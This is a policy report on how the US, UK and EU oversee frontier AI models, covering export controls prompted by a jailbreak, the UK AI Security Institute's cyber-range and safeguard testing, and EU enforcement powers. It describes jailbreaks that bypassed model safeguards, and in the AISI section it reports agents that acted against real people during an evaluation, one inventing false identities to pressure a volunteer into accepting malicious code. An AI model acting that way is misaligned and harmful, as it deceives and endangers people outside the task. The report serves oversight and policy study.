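The third claim depends on the idea of a deemed export. Any "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. For example, if a company in California shows controlled designs to a visiting French engineer, the law treats this as sending the designs to France. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign persons.

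This works well for an Anthropic employee who handles the model's weights, but badly for a customer. Fable 5 is a hosted model, so it runs on servers the developer controls, and the customer sends it questions and receives answers without seeing the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that do not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Companies still rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the bureau's powers to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau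 already had those powers.

The government has two possible replies. One is that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which somebody asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

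*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses the other reply, that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. This might justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

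The order's scope was also unusual. The rule on military intelligence applies to named countries, but Lutnick's letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Mayer Brown describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as unprecedented. The order also applied to some of the researchers Anthropic might have needed to fix the flaw.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the order would survive in court. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". No judge decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers at Spencer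 Fane.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the controls on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same capability, who had done the technical evaluations, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. They also asked whether it had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. An agency would normally settle most of these questions before acting.

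### Who made the decision, and why

Trump personally authorised the controls and asked Lutnick to coordinate the response. Transformer, drawing on Politico, reports that the others who weighed in were Bessent, Cairncross, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce. None of them ran a body that tests AI models. Once the models were offline, Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore them. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for demands closer to those of David Sacks.

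The administration said Anthropic had lost its trust. Two White House officials gave their account to the Washington Post, in an article that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations due to get access to Mythos, and officials had approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. At that point the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency already wanted export controls, but others in the administration thought them too drastic.

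These officials saw Amazon's warning as evidence of another lapse by Anthropic. Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. People close to the company said that it quickly cut off the Korean firm, that it did not withhold the firm's name, and that the government did not threaten export controls until that Friday. In its public statement, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. Anthropic accepts that the government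 should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so under a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The published facts do not show who was right about the Friday conversations, but the jailbreak alone does not explain the order very well. The jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, yet the controls also covered Mythos 5, which selected partners received with many of those safeguards already removed. A rule about nationality also would not stop an American criminal from using the technique. The order makes more sense as a response to the dispute over foreign recipients. Lutnick's first concession supports this reading, since he released the more dangerous version to a list of US organisations while the public version stayed blocked. The jailbreak may have given the security agencies an opportunity to take a step they already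 wanted.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it first to a "small group of trusted partners". OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with officials. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, which implies more government control than sharing names does. A complaint from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, implies the same. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

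OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the order of 2 June. The government later approved a wider release, and CAISI was again only marginally involved. This intervention was gentler than the one against Anthropic, since it came before the public had the model and nobody lost a service they depended on. The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI's main competitor had just lost its best products for two weeks. One person familiar with the Anthropic letter told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to defy the White House.

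### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The earlier dispute between Anthropic and the administration was about what the government could do with the company's models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given a US business. Under that label, the armed forces could not use the models, and contractors could not use them in their work for the Pentagon.

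Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

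Every developer can influence its own models, so the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI to the armed forces. The ruling does not settle whether the June controls were lawful, because they rested on another statute. The two cases suggest that courts can take months to review an intervention that affects a company within hours. Anthropic got Fable 5 back by negotiating, long before a court could have ruled on the order.

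### Speed, error and favouritism

The shutdown came about a day after Jassy's call with Bessent. If Amazon had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities, that speed could have prevented serious attacks, and a procedure with weeks of hearings would have been too slow. The episode also shows that the US government had a practical means of stopping a frontier model, contrary to a common assumption.

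On the published evidence, though, this looks like a false alarm that did considerable harm. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software before attackers could exploit it also lost access. A more limited order could have paused Fable 5 for a few days while CAISI examined the technique, and left Mythos 5 available.

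Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since started to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. The scale would help officials decide more consistently, but they would need their own testers to score jailbreaks, because the companies drafting it also sell the models.

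There are real reasons to suspect favouritism. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order by recalling that the Pentagon had "kicked" Anthropic out. An official explained the difference in treatment to Axios by saying that no other model then reached the level of Mythos. Other facts also make a simple vendetta less likely. Bessent and Wiles had met Amodei in April to repair relations, and they later pushed to reopen access. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic was harmed, and the administration delayed OpenAI's next model too. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. But because the letter was secret and no criteria were published, neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the company had been treated differently from its competitors.

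The way this warning reached the government is also a poor model for future ones. Jassy reached the Treasury Secretary within hours because he happened to be on the phone to the White House. A warning from a large investor deserves attention, but someone with the right expertise should check it before the president acts.

Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could, without a new law, publish a temporary control naming the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know in advance whether its model was covered. This would address the secrecy and some of the risk of unequal treatment, but only Congress or the courts can settle whether using a hosted model is an export. Export law would also do little about dangers that don't involve foreigners, such as a model escaping its developer's control inside the United States.

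The controls hit allied countries especially hard. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments there lost access to the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback, because few could afford to train their own frontier models.

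## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain is one of the allies that depend on American frontier models. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Britain does have AISI, which a column in Mint calls the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models. AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, and its findings reach the prime minister quickly. But it has no more legal power over developers than CAISI does, and in September 2026 this left it without access to at least one important model.

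### How Britain set it up

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. Sunak recalls them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, according to a New York Times feature. That November he announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The company leaders' access to a prime minister helped to create a body that looks for faults in their products. The institute could not stop them from selling those products, which probably made them more willing to welcome it.

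By May 2026 AISI had about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Some turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for what they call a "tour of duty" at the institute, where only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 (about $195,000). Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

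That is about the same as the usual maximum at CAISI, so higher pay does not explain AISI's larger staff. AISI can afford more posts, and London salaries outside government are lower than those in San Francisco. The work may also be more attractive. Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

Sunak set up AISI as part of a government department, without an act of Parliament. It therefore cannot demand access to a model, approve one or delay a release. Its researchers test what developers choose to give them and do not learn how those developers trained the leading models.

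Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In September 2025, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported that ministers had apparently not even published a consultation. Ministers were also trying to attract AI companies to Britain, which gave them a reason to put off a dispute with those companies. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, attributes the delay to "competing priorities" and proposes making AISI the regulator.

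### What it costs

Published figures for AISI's funding differ because they cover different periods and purposes.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £360 million, published in May 2026 | Government money behind the institute, apparently since 2023 |
| £240 million | The government's grant in 2025 |
| About £66 million a year | The annual budget, as published in September 2026 |
| £120 million, announced in October 2026 | Additional money for AISI |
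| £500 million, in the October 2026 Budget | Testing of frontier AI, but also cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils |

The £360 million cannot include the additional £120 million, because the New York Times published the £360 million figure five months earlier. That £240 million and £120 million add up to the same amount is a coincidence. At £66 million a year, the 2025 grant would last a little over three and a half years. The effect of the new money depends on how fast AISI spends it. If spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget to about £106 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also lists £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI.

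AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used. That is about nine times CAISI's regular $10 million, or six times the $15 million it had in 2026 with the technology-fund loan. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of AISI's budget, which is close to the first ratio. AISI spends slightly more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need.

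AISI exceeds CAISI by more in budget than in staff. If AISI has about 100 people and CAISI has about 30, roughly the number its budget could pay for, AISI spends two to three times as much per employee. Much of the difference presumably goes to computing, contractors and grants to outside researchers.

### What the testing has produced

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, published its evaluation six days later. The speed was useful because almost all the other evidence of what the model could do came from Anthropic's own account.

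AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had to find and exploit weaknesses to retrieve hidden pieces of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The second kind uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a long attack in full. The attack in AISI's range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

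| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The same | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| The same | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
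| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| The same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in one AISI evaluation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the figure as three of ten. AISI also warned in April that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success showed only that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems.

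AISI built Zero Energy to answer that objection. It represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two such models had succeeded.

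Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve straight successes do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, because a model with an 80% success rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. But luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between these two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

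Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one Windows security feature. No human or AI defenders responded to what the models did. The network was small and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

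AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute is right that better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve a model's performance. But because of the error, the test does not show that either model would have succeeded from the planned starting point. AISI is correcting this in the next version, which will test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

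The episode also exposed a practical problem for any testing agency, which can't use a range to tell which model is more dangerous once every new model solves it. AISI's hardest range stopped being useful for this comparison the first time AISI used it.

AISI's work on safeguards gets less attention but affects products more directly. In spring 2026, its testers took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with several of these discoveries in their system cards. OpenAI says in its account of GPT-6 Astra that it retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so one finding can also protect later models.

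AI models' safeguards have become harder to break. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Developers also do their own testing, so the improvement is not due to AISI alone.

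Testing powerful models carries risks. On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access but had no system for monitoring them as they worked. It admitted that it had not revisited the risk quickly enough as models improved. It has since tightened its controls, and it ran Zero Energy without an internet connection.

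### How findings reach ministers

In addition to its reporting line, AISI has had a direct link to the prime minister through a member of its staff. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, who was prime minister until July. Someone with both jobs can explain a technical result directly to the prime minister, so the important part is less likely to be left out of somebody else's summary. The arrangement depends on one person and on the prime minister's willingness to listen, but CAISI had nothing similar when the White House was deciding whether to shut down Fable 5.

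AISI's other main connection is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's security design. On the day the results came out, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, published advice based on them in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves, though he said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He advised organisations to install security updates within hours and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

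Haigh also cited AISI's work in predicting that open models would have similar abilities during 2027, because they follow the most advanced models by four to six months. But AISI had based its estimate on progress up to February 2026 and cautioned that it did not predict whether open models would match the later jumps.

Advice of this kind gives testing some value even when the government cannot delay a release. In the invented example from the background section, a test without a power to delay left the expected loss at 3. If a warning lets organisations avoid a quarter of the harm from each dangerous model the test catches, the loss falls to 2.4, ignoring any losses from false warnings. With the power to delay, it would fall to about 1.1.

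Between 10 and 13 November, AISI ran its tests on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, which had rated the model's hacking abilities "Critical", launched it about a week later. OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards in the released version, and they may well be adequate. But the company alone decided that they were, and AISI could not have delayed the launch if it had disagreed.

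### The loss of model access in September 2026

In early September Henry de Zoete, who now runs AISI, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's new Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made the model available only to US organisations. He said AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month Politico reported that this was part of a wider policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which had told CAISI in June to stop publishing, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story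 Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

| Claim | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete, in a letter to Parliament |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review | An American and a British official, both unnamed |
| AISI lost access to other models | Ministers never confirmed this |
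| AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister |
| AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release | AISI |

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but AISI has publicly confirmed only one missing model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic would not comment on the Politico report. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to widen access to foreign partners as soon as possible. Nobody has shown that the White House's request was an order, but three months after the export controls, Anthropic had good reason to comply.

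The American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had evaluated Mythos Preview within days of its announcement in April and helped to test Fable 5 before its release in June. American agencies may have examined those models first, or the official may have been describing a newer policy as an old one. The stated reason makes some sense, since a few weeks' head start would help American defenders, but it applies better to customers than to a trusted testing agency that might find a flaw the Americans had missed.

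On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as the end of an American block on all foreign testers, which is more than officials have confirmed. Google was also not one of the two companies named in the reported request. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that OpenAI was cooperating, but neither test involved Anthropic. The tests also don't show that Washington has dropped its request, because AISI may now be receiving models after American agencies have finished with them.

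Narayan acknowledged that the matter might not be settled for good. He said a country that relies on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

### Burnham's proposals and the missing AI bill

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July, asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. On 30 November he read its main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, where senior members of Parliament question the prime minister. AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Burnham had received the Zero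 Energy findings before he spoke, according to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
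3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third principles would deal with some of AISI's difficulties, but the G20 would have to agree to the compact by consensus, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Even if the United States agreed to general principles, Britain might still have no assurance that AISI could test the next model like Mythos. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before an earlier G20 meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

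Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This should give AISI a regular way to get its findings to ministers who can direct other departments, so it will rely less on personal contacts. The committee has no new power over developers. The government also plans to add rules on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The UK government has still not committed to a law on frontier models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. British legislation could therefore come after the Manchester summit, more than three years after Labour promised it.

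### Voluntary access or a legal right

Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect. Developers have given AISI versions of their models without safeguards, access that a badly drafted law might not have required, and have fixed many of the flaws it found. Some developers might be less open with a body that could punish them for what it found.

The weakness is that AISI can run the tests only when the developer and the US government both allow them. It has no remedy if a company withholds a model or supplies it too late. It also has a reason to avoid offending the companies, although it has published plenty of unwelcome findings. In polling reported by City AM, about three-quarters of people wanted AISI to have statutory powers, though probably few of them had thought much about what those powers should be.

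A legal right to model access would solve only part of the problem. Parliament would most naturally apply it to models on sale in Britain, and Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there. The right could instead cover any developer that does business in the country, including models the developer has not released. But if the US government told Anthropic to withhold a model and British law required the company to hand it over, Anthropic would probably obey the US government, because it has more to lose in the United States. Britain could then fine the company or bar its products, though a ban would do some harm to British users and to organisations that need the models to find their own security flaws.

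The right would be more useful against a company that withheld a model for its own commercial reasons. Nobody has shown that this has happened to AISI, but it could, and passing a law takes much longer than training a model. Parliament could give AISI a right to test models before their British release and give any power to delay releases to a separate regulator, so that developers would have less reason to treat the testers as opponents. Britain would still need an agreement with the US government for models that it wants to keep in the United States, and the best thing Britain can offer in return is the quality of AISI's testing.

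## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union already has the kind of legal powers that Britain has put off creating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a developer's documents, evaluate its models, have them taken off the European market and fine the company. It acts through a department called the AI Office. By early December the AI Office had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, requesting information, and lawyers were disputing whether the law covered the incidents the office was asking about.

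### Which models the law covers

Most of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk", which in practice include the frontier models, have further duties.

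Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can change this number without a new statute, a flexibility that Winter and Bullock recommend. A developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Possible grounds for designation, according to the recitals in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The example model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below both the American and the European threshold, but the Commission could still designate it.

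Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of knowing that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may learn of a model months before its release, as US officials would have under Biden's order.

Article 55 imposes four duties on the developer. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under that definition,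 a developer might not have to report an AI agent that broke into a company's network but did little damage.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain how to evaluate a model or what a risk assessment should contain. Those details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

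Developers who sign the safety chapter write two main documents. A company-wide framework sets out the levels of risk the company will accept, the safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and who is responsible. A model report describes how the company applied the framework to one model and gives the test results and the reasons for releasing it. The AI Office receives both documents without the redactions companies make in public versions.

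This gives officials something definite to check. Suppose a framework promises an extra security review for any model that can break into a hardened network. If the model report records such a break-in but no review, the AI Office can see that the company broke its promise without running any tests. However, the company only has to submit the report by the time it releases the model, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the report.

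The Code also fills the gap in incident reporting. It sets a deadline of five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and two days if the model has disrupted critical infrastructure.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

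Refusing the Code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that does not follow the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means. The AI Office must then judge the company's own method, which takes more work than checking a standard report. The Office may also have less to enforce, because the Act requires testing without specifying who must do it. The expectation that outside experts take part comes from the Code, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described it as an obligation under the Act.

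### What the Commission can do

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | The information under Article 91 is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
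| 93 | Request compliance or safeguards, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For safeguards, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer must first have a chance to respond |

A developer that refuses a request for information, or denies access for an evaluation, can be fined for that alone. It can challenge any fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

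The highest possible fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with €60 billion in sales:

0.03 × €60 billion = €1.8 billion

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with sales below €500 million. The fines of up to 7% that press reports sometimes mention are for prohibited uses of AI, such as unfair social scoring.

The maximum fine of €1.8 billion is about 11 days of this company's sales. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, a withdrawal from that market would lose it €1 billion in sales a month, which would exceed the fine within two months. Withdrawal is therefore the greater threat to a large developer, but it also hurts European customers, as the American shutdown of Fable 5 did.

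The European Commission's "first tool of choice" is what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", private talks with developers about how they assess risks. It keeps its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough.

### The AI Office's staff

These powers depend on a fairly small group of people. In February 2024 the Commission planned an office of about 100 people, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. By the end of July 2026 the office had 145 staff in six teams, but two of the teams do most of the work on frontier models. According to Soares, the regulation and compliance team has 34 people and the AI safety team has 38.

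| Compliance and safety teams | People |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | 72 |
| If the Commission fills the 38 posts it has proposed for 2027 | 110 |
| Recommended for 2030 by Pour Demain, a think tank | At least 160 |
| Demanded by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, in December 2024 | At least 200 |

The new posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain's finding that the planned staffing and funding appear inadequate for the work ahead. The safety team is probably a little larger than all of CAISI but much smaller than AISI, and unlike them it also has to prepare legal cases. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of Parliament in June that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

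The EU AI Office has had difficulty recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes. Staff have to be EU citizens, whereas AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, about 20 months later.

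Outsiders make up for some of this. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating dangerous capabilities. The 60 independent experts on its scientific panel, listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, include Yoshua Bengio and people from several testing organisations. Members do not have to be EU citizens and can keep their other jobs, so the Commission gets advice from people it could not hire. Under Article 90 the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation.

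The panel started late. According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the enforcement powers took effect. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), published the day after that year ended, reports that the panel had only "recently held its first meeting".

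### Who shaped the rules

Developers and governments argued over these duties before the Act passed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of large models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French company Mistral, whose advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O, had also pressed for lighter rules. The final Act made the duties binding but left much of their content to a code, so the argument continued over the drafting of the code.

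Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and around 1,000 people and organisations took part, but they did not have equal access to the experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model developers got their own workshops with the experts. There was a practical reason for this, since the developers would have to carry out the tests. Still, a company that can explain in a small meeting why a requirement is unworkable has an advantage over a charity that sends in written comments.

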